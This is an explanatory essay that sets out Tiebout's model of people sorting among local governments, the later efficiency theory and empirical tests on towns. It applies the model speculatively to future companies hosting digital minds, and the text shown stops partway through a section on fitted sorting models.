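# Tiebout sorting and its assumptions, applied to competing hosts of digital minds

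## Tiebout's argument, and what towns and hosts have in common

Tiebout sorting is the process by which people who want similar public services come to live in the same place, because each of them chose it. In *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, the economist Charles Tiebout (1956) argued that people who can choose among many local governments reveal by their choice which services they want and what they will pay for them, so competition for residents can partly substitute for a market. The article is the most cited in public economics, according to Fischel (2006), in *The Tiebout Model at Fifty*. Fischel credits the economist Wallace Oates with giving the theory its empirical content, and notes that "vote with their feet", the phrase by which many people know the idea, is not Tiebout's.

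Tiebout had American suburbs in mind. His reasoning might also apply to companies that host digital minds as software on their computers, though no such hosts exist yet. If these minds could choose among companies, and could leave, would competition serve them as well as Tiebout thought it served suburban households? Nobody appears to have published a study that applies his model to this question. Economists have tested his assumptions on towns, but claims about hosts of digital minds have to be inferred from the model, the evidence on towns and online communities, and what people have written about digital minds.

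### The problem Tiebout answered

Following the economist Paul Samuelson, Tiebout defined a public good as one that people consume in common, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. National defence is the usual example. He also defined it more loosely as a good that someone should produce but for which there is no feasible way to charge users.

Suppose that a hundred households live by a beach, and each would pay up to $300 a year for a lifeguard, who costs $20,000 a year. The lifeguard is worth $30,000 to them in total, so they should hire one. But the town council does not know how much each household would pay, so it has to ask. If it then splits the bill in proportion to the answers, a household that claims to place no value on a lifeguard saves its $200 share and still gets one, because the other ninety-nine answers add up to $29,700, which covers the cost. If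 every household reasons this way, the town hires no lifeguard, and together the households are $10,000 worse off than if it had.

Samuelson put the general point in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* in 1954. "It is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals", he wrote, in a passage that the web essay *Paul Samuelson* (2017) quotes, and he concluded that no decentralised system of prices could find the right level of such goods. The reason lies in how individual demands add up. With a private good, everyone faces one price and buys a different quantity. With a public good, everyone gets one quantity, G, and values it differently. The right quantity is the one at which the residents' values for one more unit, added together, equal the cost of that unit:

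MB₁(G) + MB₂(G) + … + MBₙ(G) = MC(G)

Here MB₁ is the first resident's marginal benefit, meaning what one more unit is worth to her, and MC is the marginal cost. Only one person knows each term on the left. A resident who understates her own term pays less and hardly changes G, whereas a shopper who pretends not to want bread goes without it.

Richard Musgrave, the other economist Tiebout set out to answer, approached the problem through taxation. In *The Voluntary Exchange Theory of Public Economy*, Musgrave (1939) raised objections to the theory that citizens and the state exchange taxes for services much as buyers and sellers do, and presented a planning view of public spending alongside it. On Tiebout's reading, both economists had shown that the problem has only a conceptual solution. If a government could force everyone to reveal their true preferences, it could compute the right amount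 of each good and the right tax for each person, but no government can do that. In practice, Tiebout wrote, politicians picture the wants of a "typical voter" and raise the money according to ability to pay. He thought this unsatisfactory and wanted an arrangement that would make voters reveal their preferences, satisfy those preferences as a private market would, and tax people accordingly.

### How choosing a town reveals a preference

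Tiebout accepted the pessimistic result for national spending, but he objected that Samuelson and Musgrave had tacitly assumed a single central government, when much public spending is local. By Tiebout's figures, American local governments spent about $17 billion on goods and services in fiscal year 1954, while the federal government spent about $15 billion outside defence. Much of the local money went on local public goods, which are services shared by everyone in one place and few people outside it, such as a beach or a town's police.

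Tiebout's example is a city resident about to move to the suburbs. If she has children, she may look for a town that spends heavily on schools, while someone else may want a municipal golf course. Each town has already more or less fixed what it provides and what it charges, so residents adjust by choosing among towns. A national government, by contrast, has to find out what its citizens want and adjust to them.

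Her choice of town reveals information that her answer to a questionnaire would not. In an invented example, towns A and B are identical except that A has a beach and would tax her $900 a year, while B has no beach and would tax her $700. If she picks A, the beach is worth at least $200 a year to her. If she also passes over town C, which is otherwise identical but has a longer beach and a tax of $1,000, the extra length is worth at most $100 a year to her. She cannot avoid the beach tax by understating how much she likes beaches, because the only way to avoid it is to live in a town without a beach.

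Resident i settles in the town j that gives her the largest value of vᵢ(gⱼ) − tⱼ. Here gⱼ is the bundle of services and rules that comes with living in the town, vᵢ(gⱼ) is what that bundle is worth to her in money, and tⱼ is the tax. Each town she turns down limits what vᵢ can be. More towns, and more varied ones, narrow these limits and bring her closer to the bundle she would have designed for herself. Her choice doesn't show how much she values each part of a bundle. If A and B had differed in their schools as well as their beaches, her move to A would have shown only that she preferred A's combination.

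Once people have settled, each city manager knows what to buy. Tiebout pictured the managers going to a national market and bidding for a certain number of units of police for one town, twice as many for another, and so on, until the total came close to what residents would have asked for if forced to state their preferences honestly. Governments in this model don't try to find out what residents want. Governments that attract the right number of residents are, in his phrase, "adopted by" the economic system.

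Tiebout supported the analogy with a thought experiment about private goods, in which a law requires everyone in a given community to spend their money in one prescribed pattern. People who can move freely choose the community whose pattern matches how they would have spent the money anyway, and the city manager replaces the middleman by buying for all of them together. Resources end up exactly where an ordinary market would have put them. To get the same result for public goods, Tiebout had to assume that costs were constant, that there were infinitely many communities and that a community could consist of one person. He did not take that version seriously, remarking that it solves the problem by the trite device of making each person his own municipal government. His main model is more modest and rests on seven assumptions.

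### The seven assumptions

1. Residents can move freely and do move to whichever community suits them best. Their preferences are set, so they arrive already knowing what they want.
2. Residents know how communities differ in taxes and services, and they act on those differences.
3. There are many communities to choose from.
4. A person's income does not depend on where he or she lives. Tiebout suggested imagining that everyone lives on dividends.
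5. There are no spillovers: one community's services neither help nor harm another community.
6. For each bundle there is an optimum number of residents, the number at which the community can supply that bundle at the lowest average cost. The optimum exists because something the community needs is fixed in quantity.
7. Communities below their optimum size try to attract residents, communities above it try to lose them, and those at the optimum try to stay there.

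Tiebout considered the sixth and seventh assumptions the unfamiliar ones and explained them at some length. The sixth treats a town like a firm, whose average cost falls as it grows and then rises once some resource runs short. In a suburb, the limit might come from land and from zoning laws against apartment buildings. In Tiebout's example, a town's best size given its residents' preferences is 13,000 people, who together want 500 yards of beach. The town has 600 yards. If it doubled to 26,000 people with the same tastes, they would want 1,000 yards, 400 more than it has. Other people who want the same kind of life therefore have to find it in a second town with its own beach.

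The limited beach explains why the town cannot absorb everyone who would like to live there, but it does not by itself explain why the best size is 13,000. At one yard for every 26 people, 600 yards would serve 15,600. The assumption has to supply some limit on size, because a town that could grow forever at no extra cost per head would have no reason to turn anyone away, and the model could not determine how many towns there would be.

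Tiebout admitted that the fixed factor also makes the model imperfect. Someone who wanted to be resident number 13,001 must take the next best town. She loses little if it is nearly identical to her first choice, but otherwise she may lose a lot. Theorists went on to study whether sorting leads to an efficient result even when all seven assumptions hold.

For the seventh assumption, Tiebout could easily find towns that wanted to grow in 1956. He named Park Forest near Chicago and Levittown near New York, housing developments that needed to fill up. Towns trying to shrink were harder to find, since "no alderman in his right political mind" would say that his city was too big. But Tiebout argued that people leave an overfull city anyway, in search of better schools and more parks.

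### What Tiebout conceded

Tiebout did not claim that real households meet his first two assumptions. In his example on the cost of moving, lifeguards across the country organise and win higher wages, which raises taxes in every town with a beach. Residents who care little for beaches must then decide whether the tax saving is worth the cost of moving to a town without one. If enough of them move, the country employs fewer lifeguards, much as people buy less of anything when its price rises. If moving costs more than they would save in tax, they stay and keep paying for lifeguards they do not much want. Residents register their demand by moving, so the more it costs to move, Tiebout wrote, the worse the allocation of resources.

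Tiebout's defence was that private markets have the same flaw, because a shopper also has to travel to the shop. He pictured a household walking to a community where the taxes are posted, just as it walks to a market where the prices are posted. The comparison holds in principle, but it understates how hard it is to switch towns. A shopper who regrets a purchase loses one trip and changes one item, whereas a family that wants a different local school has to change its house, its neighbours and every other local service as well.

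Tiebout also acknowledged that people do not have perfect information or fixed preferences, and that researchers had barely studied why people choose the communities they do. He wrote that the few studies he knew of seemed to show "a surprising awareness" of differences in taxes and services, but he cited only one unpublished paper, by the sociologist Wendell Bell, which was thin support even for 1956. He concluded from his concessions about mobility and knowledge that policies that make moving easier, or that tell residents more about what towns offer, should improve how local governments spend their money.

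Tiebout concluded that local government compares poorly with a textbook market but "need not take a back seat" to actual markets, which have monopolies and frictions. His claim can therefore hold even if one of his assumptions fails, provided the failure is no worse than those buyers tolerate in other markets. Any new kind of place that someone tries to fit into the model should be judged by the same standard.

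### Digital minds, hosts and world operators

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software. Emulations, which are made by copying the structure and working of a particular human brain into software, fit Tiebout's model most readily. An emulation would start out with a human being's wants, which it could act on when choosing where to live. People disagree about whether software could have interests of its own. The comparison with towns has to assume that digital minds do, since otherwise their choice of home would reveal nothing that mattered to anyone.

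Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, reserve the word "emulation" for a model that reproduces a brain's behaviour by reproducing its internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. They contrast this with a language model trained on a person's diary. The language model may imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up. An emulation would either find the memory or report that it was missing.

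No human emulation exists, and none is close. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. A map published in September 2026 covers the more than 166,000 neurons of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord (Live Science, *New map of a male fly central nervous system*). Videos of simulated flies playing computer games soon followed, but Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that nobody has uploaded a fly, because the map gives the number of connections between neurons but not their exact strength and timing. Lifelike movement doesn't prove much either. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) joined a worm's wiring diagram to a simulated fly body, trained a network to translate between the two, and got realistic walking. Max Schons, who co-wrote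 the 2025 survey, says in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that he expects a human brain on a computer within the next few decades, not the next few years.

If emulations are developed, a host will have to run the hardware each digital mind lives on. A world operator sets the rules of the virtual world the mind lives in. One company might do both jobs, or a mind might run on one firm's machines and live in a world that another organisation governs. The parts of Tiebout's model correspond to this setting roughly as follows.

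| In Tiebout's towns | Among digital minds |
| --- | --- |
| Resident | Digital mind |
| Town government | Host, together with the world operator where that is someone else |
| Tax | Fee |
| Schools, policing, parks, beach | Rules of the world, security, backup, shared spaces |
| Moving house | Transferring the mind to another host, entering another world, or both |
| Fixed factor, such as land or a beach | Uncertain: perhaps hardware, staff, or the size of society that residents will tolerate |

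Some of these matches are closer than others. Tiebout's city manager follows the wishes of the town's older residents and loses his job if he lets taxes rise above those of similar towns. A company answers to its owners, so its fee will include whatever profit competition allows, and it will seek customers instead of waiting for them to adopt it. The last row is the weakest match, because a virtual beach can be as long as its designer likes, and it is far from obvious what would keep a host from growing without limit.

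How much an observer can learn from a mind's choices also depends on whether its host and world operator are separate. If one body supplies the hardware and another sets the rules, the mind makes two choices and reveals two preferences. It could leave a world whose rules it disliked and keep a host that it trusted with its backups. If one company supplies both, the mind must accept or reject the combination, just as a family choosing a town has to accept the police force along with the school. Its decision then reveals less about its preferences.

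### What a host sells to one mind, and what its residents share

Much of what a host supplies does not raise Samuelson's problem. Processing time and storage are ordinary private goods. When one mind uses a second of a processor's time, no other mind can use that second, and the host can meter it and bill for it. A mind that understates how much it wants gets less, so it has no reason to do so. Hosts could sell both goods by the unit, as power companies sell electricity, and a mind that wanted more could buy more without moving.

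Tiebout's argument is useful for things that all residents have to receive in the same form. A rule about what residents may do to one another has to apply to everyone in a world to be effective. Defences against intruders protect all the minds on a machine together, and a public square has one design. Even speed is partly shared, though it looks like a private purchase, because two minds must run at about the same pace to hold a conversation. Everyone who takes part in a world's common life therefore has to run at about the same pace.

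These services need not be pure public goods, which are equally available to everyone and cost nothing extra to provide to one more user. The economist James Buchanan, in Econlib's *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, calls this definition highly restrictive. Tiebout's example of a beach doesn't meet it, because beaches get crowded. A software defence that works for a thousand minds may come close, since protecting one more adds little to the cost. But moderators, whether human or automated, have more disputes to settle as a population grows.

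Unlike Samuelson's national government, a host can refuse to serve a mind that does not pay. This lets it collect the money, but it still has to find out how much of each shared service to provide. Suppose it asks residents how much they value stricter moderation. If it sets each resident's fee according to the answer, residents gain by understating. If it charges everyone the same fee whatever they answer, residents gain by exaggerating how much they want stricter or looser moderation. The town council has the same problem with its lifeguard. But residents cannot fake their choice of one host's rules and fee over those of another host they could have joined.

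Backup is partly a private good and partly a shared one. The storage that holds a spare copy of one mind is private, so a nervous resident could pay for five copies while a neighbour paid for one. But a host would probably set some policies for everybody, such as who may open or restart a copy, how far from the main machines the copies sit, and what happens to them if the company fails. A mind that disliked those policies would have to persuade the host to change them or move to another host, because buying more storage would not exempt it from them.

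Software could also reduce what residents have to share, in ways that physical towns cannot. A world operator might give every resident a private beach, or filter what each of them sees so that two neighbours in the same square perceive different buildings. In the extreme case, each mind would live alone in a world with rules of its own choosing. Tiebout dismissed this one-person municipality as trite unless some sociological variable came in, but for digital minds it is at least technically imaginable. A mind content to live alone would then have little reason to choose one host over another except hardware, security and price, while one that wanted neighbours would still have to accept some common rules.

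## When sorting is efficient in theory

Tiebout made his case mostly in prose, and later economists worked out when the argument holds. They ask whether an arrangement is Pareto efficient, which means that no change could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. An arrangement that avoids waste in this sense can still be unfair. If a host took nearly everything its residents earned, the arrangement could still be efficient, because any change that helped the residents might leave the host's owners worse off.

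An efficient system of towns needs the right number of towns, the right people in each, and the right amount of each service. Stiglitz (1982), in *The Theory of Local Public Goods Twenty-Five Years After Tiebout*, used these conditions to check whether competition among communities leads to an efficient supply of public goods, as competition among firms does for private goods. He concluded that it does so only under "very special and unreasonable assumptions", although he still thought the idea of choosing a community was important for policy.

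The claim that sorting works may mean only that a stable arrangement exists, in which nobody wants to move. A stronger claim is that this arrangement is efficient. A still stronger claim is that people would reach an efficient arrangement by moving one at a time, each to whatever place looks best at that moment. The proofs of these claims need different assumptions, and proving that a stable arrangement exists does not show that it is a good one.

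### A community of one

The solitary mind with a world to itself is like the one-person community in a version of the model that Tiebout dismissed as trite, in which costs are constant and a community can be that small. Everyone finds an exact match, since anyone whom no existing community suits can form one alone. The result is the same as in a private market because people have no reason to share. If a service costs $200 a head whether one person buys it or a thousand do, neighbours save nothing by buying it together. Each can buy her own, as she buys bread, so Samuelson's problem of hidden preferences never arises.

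Some costs of a mind living alone on rented hardware might fit this pattern. Processor time and storage should cost about the same per mind whether the customer is alone or one of thousands. Defence against intruders is different, because someone has to design and maintain it however many minds it protects. If that work costs $1 million a year, a mind with its own defence pays the full amount, while each of 10,000 minds sharing one pays $100. A solitary mind could buy protection from a firm that serves many others, but then it is sharing again and has to accept a common design. It also can't buy company by the unit, as it can storage. Living alone solves the problem of public goods only for a mind that wants few things others would help pay for or create.

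### How sorting can fail

In *A Critique of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures*, Bewley (1981) formalized the theory and proved that stable arrangements exist and are efficient under very special assumptions, which he said make local public goods "essentially private". He then relaxed those assumptions in several ways and built examples in which no stable arrangement exists, or in which one exists but is inefficient. He concluded that the idea does not lead to a satisfactory general theory. Other economists' work shows how both kinds of failure arise.

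A stable arrangement may not exist when the population does not divide evenly into towns of the best size. Allouch, Conley and Wooders (2008), in *Anonymous Price Taking Equilibrium in Tiebout Economies with a Continuum of Agents*, credit this insight to 1970s papers by Mark Pauly and Myrna Wooders. The smallest case has three people and a best size of two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two people living together create $20 of benefit a day to divide between them, three create only $24 because they get in one another's way, and a person alone gets $4.

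If two of them pair up and take $10 each, the person left out has $4. She can offer one of the pair $11 to leave and live with her, and keep $9 for herself. Whoever is newly alone can then make a similar offer, and the reshuffling never ends. If all three live together and take $8 each, any two of them would do better by leaving together. To stop every pair from leaving, each pair would need at least $20 between them, which takes $30 in total, and the three can never create more than $24.

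But the threesome is stable if people can only move alone, because anyone who left would drop from $8 to $4. Economists therefore use two tests of stability. An arrangement is a Nash equilibrium if no single person gains by moving, and it is in the core if no group gains by leaving together. The core might be the more relevant test for digital minds if they could communicate quickly and arrange a joint transfer. The ability to move together would make stability harder to achieve, but it would also help minds escape bad arrangements.

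Stiglitz described two arrangements that are inefficient even though nobody would gain by moving alone. One is an overcrowded city. Suppose that 200,000 people live in a city, that life would be best in a city of 100,000, and that a second site stands empty. Everyone would be better off if half the population moved there together, but nobody wants to move first because one person cannot pay for schools and roads. Some governments have used arguments of this kind to justify policies that draw people away from large cities.

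His other example has two islands, one with a long beach and no hills, the other with a fine ski slope and no beach. By chance, the skiers settle on the beach island and build an artificial hill at great expense, while the swimmers settle on the ski island and build a poor beach. Developing the natural beach or slope would be much cheaper, but neither group has had reason to develop the attraction the other wants. A skier who moved alone would find no working ski resort, so she stays with the artificial hill. Each island spends its money sensibly given who lives there, but money is wasted because each group lives on the wrong island.

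Software might remove this mistake, since a designer could give any world both a beach and a slope. But a similar mismatch could arise over speed. Suppose one host's hardware is suited to running minds fast and another's to running them slowly and cheaply. If the minds that wanted to live fast had gathered at the slow host, and those that wanted to live slowly at the fast one, the first group might pay a great deal to speed up their host. Any of them that moved alone to the fast host would find a society running too slowly for it to join.

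A rival could profit from correcting such mistakes. Stiglitz considered a developer who sees that people are living in the wrong places, persuades them to move and keeps part of the gain. But once residents see the better arrangement, they may carry it out without paying the developer. A commercial host would be better placed to collect if it owned the machines that the group needed, because it could offer to move ten thousand minds at once and charge each a fee afterwards. If the plan required nothing scarce, another host could copy it and undercut the fee.

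### Two replies to the critique

The problem of people left over shrinks as the population grows. In Tiebout's example, the best size for a town is 13,000. If 20,000 people want that kind of town, one town fills up and 7,000 people, or 35%, are left over. If ten million people want it, fewer than 13,000 are left over, or at most 0.13%. An arrangement with so few people left over is nearly stable, and small frictions are enough to hold it together. Wooders proved a general version of this result in 1980, as Allouch and colleagues recount.

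Later work in cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can achieve by acting together, identified the condition behind such results. The condition is that small groups are "effective", meaning that groups that are small relative to the whole population can obtain almost all the gains from living together. A country of ten million meets it if a town of 13,000 can provide nearly everything that a larger town could. Wooders (1999) argues in *Multijurisdictional economies, the Tiebout Hypothesis, and sorting* that competition for residents leads to a near-optimal outcome under this condition. Allouch and colleagues object that Bewley did not recognise how important the condition is.

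Their own theorem also addresses hidden preferences. It separates a resident's hidden tastes from the visible characteristics that affect her neighbours, such as her skills. When small groups are effective in a strict sense, communities can reach an efficient arrangement by charging admission prices that depend only on the visible characteristics, because residents reveal their tastes by choosing which community to join. A host could likewise post one fee for minds that run fast and another for minds that run slowly, without asking any of them what they think of its moderation.

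Savvateev, Sorokin and Weber (2018), in *Multidimensional free-mobility equilibrium*, take the opposite case, in which a very small community is ruinously expensive. In their simplest example, resident x of community i bears the cost

cᵢ(x, mᵢ) = |x − xᵢ| + g/mᵢ

Here |x − xᵢ| is the distance between the policies she likes best and those of her community, so it measures how badly the community suits her. The fixed cost of running the community is g, and mᵢ is the share of the population that lives there and splits it. As mᵢ approaches zero, the cost per head grows without bound.

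They proved that a Nash equilibrium exists in which every available community has residents, however many communities there are. Apart from an assumption about the cost of very small communities, the main assumption is that almost nobody is exactly indifferent between two communities, so a small change in a community's size shifts only a few people. Their full model also allows for spillovers, for communities that adjust their policies and for residents who care what kind of people their neighbours are. It doesn't allow for residents who care whether one particular person lives in a community, which is a serious omission for people with families and would be just as serious for digital minds with friends.

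The general proof that an equilibrium exists does not show that it is efficient. Savvateev and colleagues show that an equilibrium is efficient for a given number of communities if, as in the formula above, the cost of a bad fit and the cost of a small population are added together. But the number of communities can itself be inefficient. Suppose 100,000 minds live with ten hosts of equal size, each with a fixed cost of $1 million a year. Every mind pays $100 a year towards that cost. With five hosts, each mind would pay $50, so everyone would be better off if each mind that had to move preferred its old host's rules by less than $50 a year. Yet a mind that moves alone from one $100 host to another saves almost nothing and gets rules that suit it less, so it has little reason to move. In this case the inefficiency comes from duplicated fixed costs, whereas Samuelson feared that society would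 provide too little of a public good.

A small group of like-minded residents can't correct this either. Suppose tastes vary along k dimensions, where k is at least two, and tastes within the group differ by no more than a small amount ε. The group's size is roughly proportional to εᵏ, and so is the saving from enlarging the community it joins. Its members' loss from a worse fit is roughly proportional to ε. When ε is small, εᵏ is much smaller, so the loss outweighs the saving. To change the old pattern, either a large group or a small group with diverse tastes has to move together, and people with diverse tastes may not want to cooperate. An arrangement can therefore persist after it stops being efficient. If filtering software made minds care less about the common rules of their world, fewer and larger hosts might become the best arrangement, but minds might stay in the small ones anyway.

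Nobody knows whether small groups would be effective among digital minds. If a host with a thousandth of all minds could supply security and company almost as well as a host with half of them, Wooders's argument would support competition. If the cost per mind kept falling until one host served nearly everyone, no small group could achieve most of the gains. An equilibrium might still exist, but the argument that competition brings it close to the optimum would no longer apply.

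### Who sets the bundle, and what they want

Savvateev and colleagues let each community's provider pursue either its own interest or its residents' welfare, and an equilibrium can exist in both cases. The provider's aims matter much more for whether that equilibrium is efficient. Tiebout's managers don't need good intentions, because residents sort themselves among policies that are already fixed. But if no manager offers what a group of residents wants, nothing in the model leads a manager to start offering it.

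Real towns elect councils, so their policies depend on what the majority wants. Suppose that extra policing costs $90, split equally among three residents who value it at $10, $20 and $90. It is worth $120 in total, so buying it is efficient, but two of the three would vote against it because their $30 share is more than it is worth to them. A majority is unlikely to choose the efficient amount when residents value a service differently, as Zidar (2018) notes in the lecture slides *Local Public Finance*. Sorting reduces this problem by grouping residents who value services similarly. However, Hansen and Kessler (2001), in *(Non-)Existence of Equilibria in Multicommunity Models*, found plausible conditions under which free movement and majority rule leave no equilibrium in which towns have the different policies that sorting needs.

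Towns also tend to tax property, so a family in a small house pays less than its neighbours for the same schools. In the model in *Inefficiencies from Metropolitan Political and Fiscal Decentralization* (Calabrese, Epple and Romano, 2011), property taxes set by vote waste most or all of what residents could gain from having many towns. A head tax, which charges every resident the same amount, would make the outcome efficient. Zoning can imitate a head tax by setting a minimum house size, and *Tiebout's Tale in Spatial Economies* relies on zoning to prove that an efficient equilibrium exists. A host would not need zoning, because it could charge each mind a flat fee for shared services.

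Renters have another reason to vote badly. Stiglitz points out that a service which attracts newcomers also raises rents. If a park is worth $50 a month to the present tenants and $80 to their potential replacements, rents may rise by $80, in which case the tenants are better off voting against the park. Digital minds would face the same problem if they voted on their world's rules while a separate host set the fee. They might reject improvements that outsiders would like, or even choose rules that put outsiders off. If the minds owned the host, they would receive the higher fees, which would weaken this motive.

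Landowners who profit from higher rents have a better incentive. Stiglitz shows that, if each community is too small to affect what residents can get elsewhere, maximising the value of its land leads it to provide the efficient level of services. The same reasoning works for a host without land. Let N identical minds each get a benefit worth v(G) from an amount G of a shared service, and let u be what each could get from another host. The highest fee the host can charge is v(G) − u, so its profit is

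N[v(G) − u] − C(G)

where C(G) is the cost of the service. One more unit of G lets the host raise every mind's fee by that unit's marginal benefit, MB. The host therefore expands the service until N × MB = MC, which is Samuelson's condition for the right amount. It gets there because it can charge for everything it adds, and it needs no concern for its residents.

A commercial host resembles this landowner more than it resembles an elected council or a manager with fixed policies. The economist Bryan Caplan would see that as an advantage. In *Tiebout Was Wrong, but Why?*, he argues that local governments run schools and police badly because competition among non-profit bodies is far inferior to competition for profit. Tiebout, however, suspected that city managers might be under more pressure than company managers to keep costs down, because the public resents taxes and anyone can look up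 what other towns spend. A host might keep its costs secret, and could then face less of this pressure than a town does.

The landowner's incentive also weakens when residents differ, because an owner gains most by pleasing people who are close to leaving or joining. Suppose a host has 1,000 minds, of which 900 strongly prefer it to any rival and 100 are ready to leave. A new rule would be worth $10 a year to each of the 100, while each of the 900 would pay $5 a year to avoid it. The host adopts the rule and raises everyone's annual fee by $10. The 100 are no worse off, so they stay. The 900 each lose $15, but they stay too, because moving would be worse. The host gains $10,000 and its residents lose $13,500. The 900 would together pay the host $10,000 to drop the plan, but a host that charges everyone the same fee cannot collect that money from them alone.

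Even where profit leads a host to the efficient bundle, the residents may not get the benefit. The economist David Friedman made this point about towns in a comment that appears in Caplan's *Absurdities of the Tiebout Model*. People who leave a town can't take its land with them, so clever rulers would provide services efficiently, tax away the value of the land and keep the money. Minds have no land to leave behind, but a host could similarly keep the value of any advantage it offered them over the next best host. In the formula above, each mind ends up with exactly u, however good the service is. Its welfare therefore depends on what other hosts would give it and whether it could move to them.

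## Tests of whether people sort among local governments

Competition can protect residents only if they notice what other places offer and move when they find something better. The evidence on whether they do comes from humans, mostly Americans deciding where to live. Nechyba (2007), in *The Efficiency and Equity of Tiebout in the United States*, would rather ask how strongly people's ability to move disciplines local governments than whether Tiebout's theory "holds". He sees little sense in the second question because the real world never fully meets the theory's conditions, just as no real market is perfect.

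Most economists have tested for sorting indirectly. They work out what should be true if people sort, such as a pattern in house prices, and then look for it, as Banzhaf and Walsh explain in *Do People Vote with Their Feet?* (2008). Fewer have checked whether people move when local conditions change.

### House prices

If buyers care about schools and taxes, they should pay more for a house in a town with good schools and less for one in a town with high taxes. Oates (1969), in *The Effects of Property Taxes and Local Public Spending on Property Values*, tested this on 53 residential New Jersey towns in the New York region, each with 10,000 to 50,000 people. He compared the median value of owner-occupied houses with the town's property tax rate and its spending per pupil, allowing for distance from Manhattan, the size and age of the houses, and residents' incomes. Tax rates also depend on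 house values, since a town with expensive houses can raise the same money at a lower rate. Oates therefore preferred a two-stage method, which first predicts each town's tax rate and school spending from its other characteristics and then uses the predictions in place of the actual figures.

He estimated that raising the tax rate from 2% to 3%, with services unchanged, would take about $1,500 off the price of a $20,000 house. Economists call this effect on prices capitalisation. To judge how complete it was, Oates had to work out how far the price would fall if buyers took full account of the extra tax. Suppose that living in a house is worth R a year, its price is V and the tax rate is t. A buyer who looks 40 years ahead and discounts the future at 5% a year values a yearly dollar at about $17.16 today, so she will pay

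V = 17.16 × (R − tV)

If the house sells for $20,000 at a 2% tax rate, R must be about $1,566. At 3%, the same equation gives a price of about $17,740. The fall of roughly $2,260 is Oates's figure for full capitalisation, and his estimate of $1,500 is about two-thirds of it. Increasing school spending from $350 to $450 per pupil added about $1,200 to the price of the same house. If a town raised its taxes and spent the money on schools, the gain would roughly offset the loss.

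Oates offered these numbers as rough orders of magnitude. King (1977) reanalysed the same data and concluded that a mistake in how Oates had modelled the tax had inflated his estimate of tax capitalisation by about 40%. Correcting for that would lower the estimate from two-thirds to a little under half. Palmon and Smith (1998), in *New Evidence on Property Tax Capitalization*, report that later researchers mostly agree that future taxes lower house prices but disagree about how much.

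Towns that spend more on schools may also be attractive for other reasons, which a comparison of towns at one date cannot rule out. Feng and Ruggieri (2025), in *Structural Extrapolation in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, reduce this problem by studying school spending referendums in Wisconsin. Districts that narrowly approved extra spending should resemble districts that narrowly rejected it, so a later gap in house prices probably comes from the spending. From 3,528 votes held between 1990 and 2022, they estimate that a 1% rise in school spending raised house prices by about 1% in districts where the vote was close. They then use a model of where people live to estimate the effect where the vote was not close. In that model, the least popular proposals would have lowered house prices, mainly because households that placed little value on school spending would have moved out.

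The economists Matthew Edel and Elliott Sclar raised a different objection in 1974, arguing that price effects like those Oates found count against the larger part of Tiebout's theory. Suppose that houses in a town with excellent schools sell for $10,000 more than identical houses in other towns with the same taxes. If those taxes would pay for equally good schools elsewhere, developers could profit by starting similar towns, and they would keep doing so until the extra $10,000 disappeared. A lasting premium therefore means something is stopping new towns from opening or old ones from growing.

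Nechyba thinks both sides were right, Oates in showing that people consider taxes and services when they choose a home, and Edel and Sclar in showing that competition among towns was incomplete. He adds that finding no price effect would not have refuted Tiebout, because full competition would also have removed the effect. House prices are therefore an awkward test, since a premium shows that buyers care about what towns offer, but the lack of one could mean either that towns compete perfectly or that buyers don't care.

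Land is the obvious obstacle to competition among towns, since nobody can build another suburb in the same spot. Economists also study clubs, which share facilities among their members but are not tied to land. Nechyba reports that in most of these models, competition among small, profit-seeking clubs is efficient if there are no spillovers. No equally general result holds once the models include land in a realistic way. Hosts of digital minds would be more like clubs. If minds kept paying one host far more than its services cost, land could not explain it, and an economist would have to look for another barrier, such as the cost of leaving or a design that rivals could not copy.

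In 1982, Jan Brueckner used house prices to test whether towns spend efficiently. As with the host that maximises profit, the total value of a town's houses is highest when the town provides the level of service that Samuelson considered efficient, because buyers consider both the benefit and the cost. A town is therefore spending too little if a small increase in spending raises the total value of its houses, and too much if the increase lowers it.

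By this standard, Oates's finding that better schools roughly made up for higher taxes is encouraging. The Wisconsin finding is less encouraging, because prices rose even though voters had approved higher taxes along with the spending. Buyers apparently wanted more school spending than those districts provided. State limits on local taxes may be one reason, since school districts in several states hold referendums to exceed them. Brueckner's test also relies on what the next buyer would pay, which may differ from what present residents want, as in Stiglitz's example of tenants who would rather not have a park.

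### How alike neighbours are

If people sort by what they want from local government, neighbours should want similar things. Edward Gramlich and Daniel Rubinfeld tested this in 1982 by using a survey of Michigan households to estimate how much local spending each household wanted. They found that people in the same community tended to want similar amounts, particularly in urban areas, where a household can choose among many communities without changing jobs. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf later looked for a related pattern over a much longer period, during which moving became cheaper.

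A survey tests Tiebout's idea more directly than house prices do, because it measures what people want and doesn't depend on how easily developers can build new towns. But neighbours can be alike for reasons unrelated to choosing a local government. For example, the residents of a town of large houses and a town of small houses might all have chosen the best house they could afford, without considering the schools. If richer people generally want to spend more on schools, a survey would still show that neighbours agreed about school spending.

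Comparing only households with the same income removes part of this problem, but it doesn't show whether the neighbours agreed before they arrived. People may get used to what their town provides, or come to share the views of those around them, whereas Tiebout assumed that they arrive knowing what they want. To separate sorting from changes in preference after the move, a researcher would need to ask the same people what they want before and after they move.

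California provided an unplanned test of whether people choose school districts for their budgets. In 1976 the state's Supreme Court ordered more equal school spending, and in 1978 voters cut the property tax in half. A household could no longer get the school budget it wanted by moving to a district that taxed and spent more. Yet, as Fischel recounts, the economists Eric Brunner and Jon Sonstelie found that Californians seemed to care about their school districts as much as before, and that test scores remained just as unequal. Fischel takes this as a sign that Tiebout's model works even without local control of taxes. It also means that much of what people want from a school district is something other than its level of spending. They might want good teaching or particular classmates for their children, and a local government can directly provide only the teaching.

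### Models fitted to where people live

Some economists build a mathematical model of sorting and test whether it can reproduce where people live. Dennis Epple and Holger Sieg did this in 1999 for towns around Boston. Such models usually assume that richer households will pay a larger increase in housing prices for a given improvement in local services. Banzhaf and Walsh also make this assumption, which is called single crossing.

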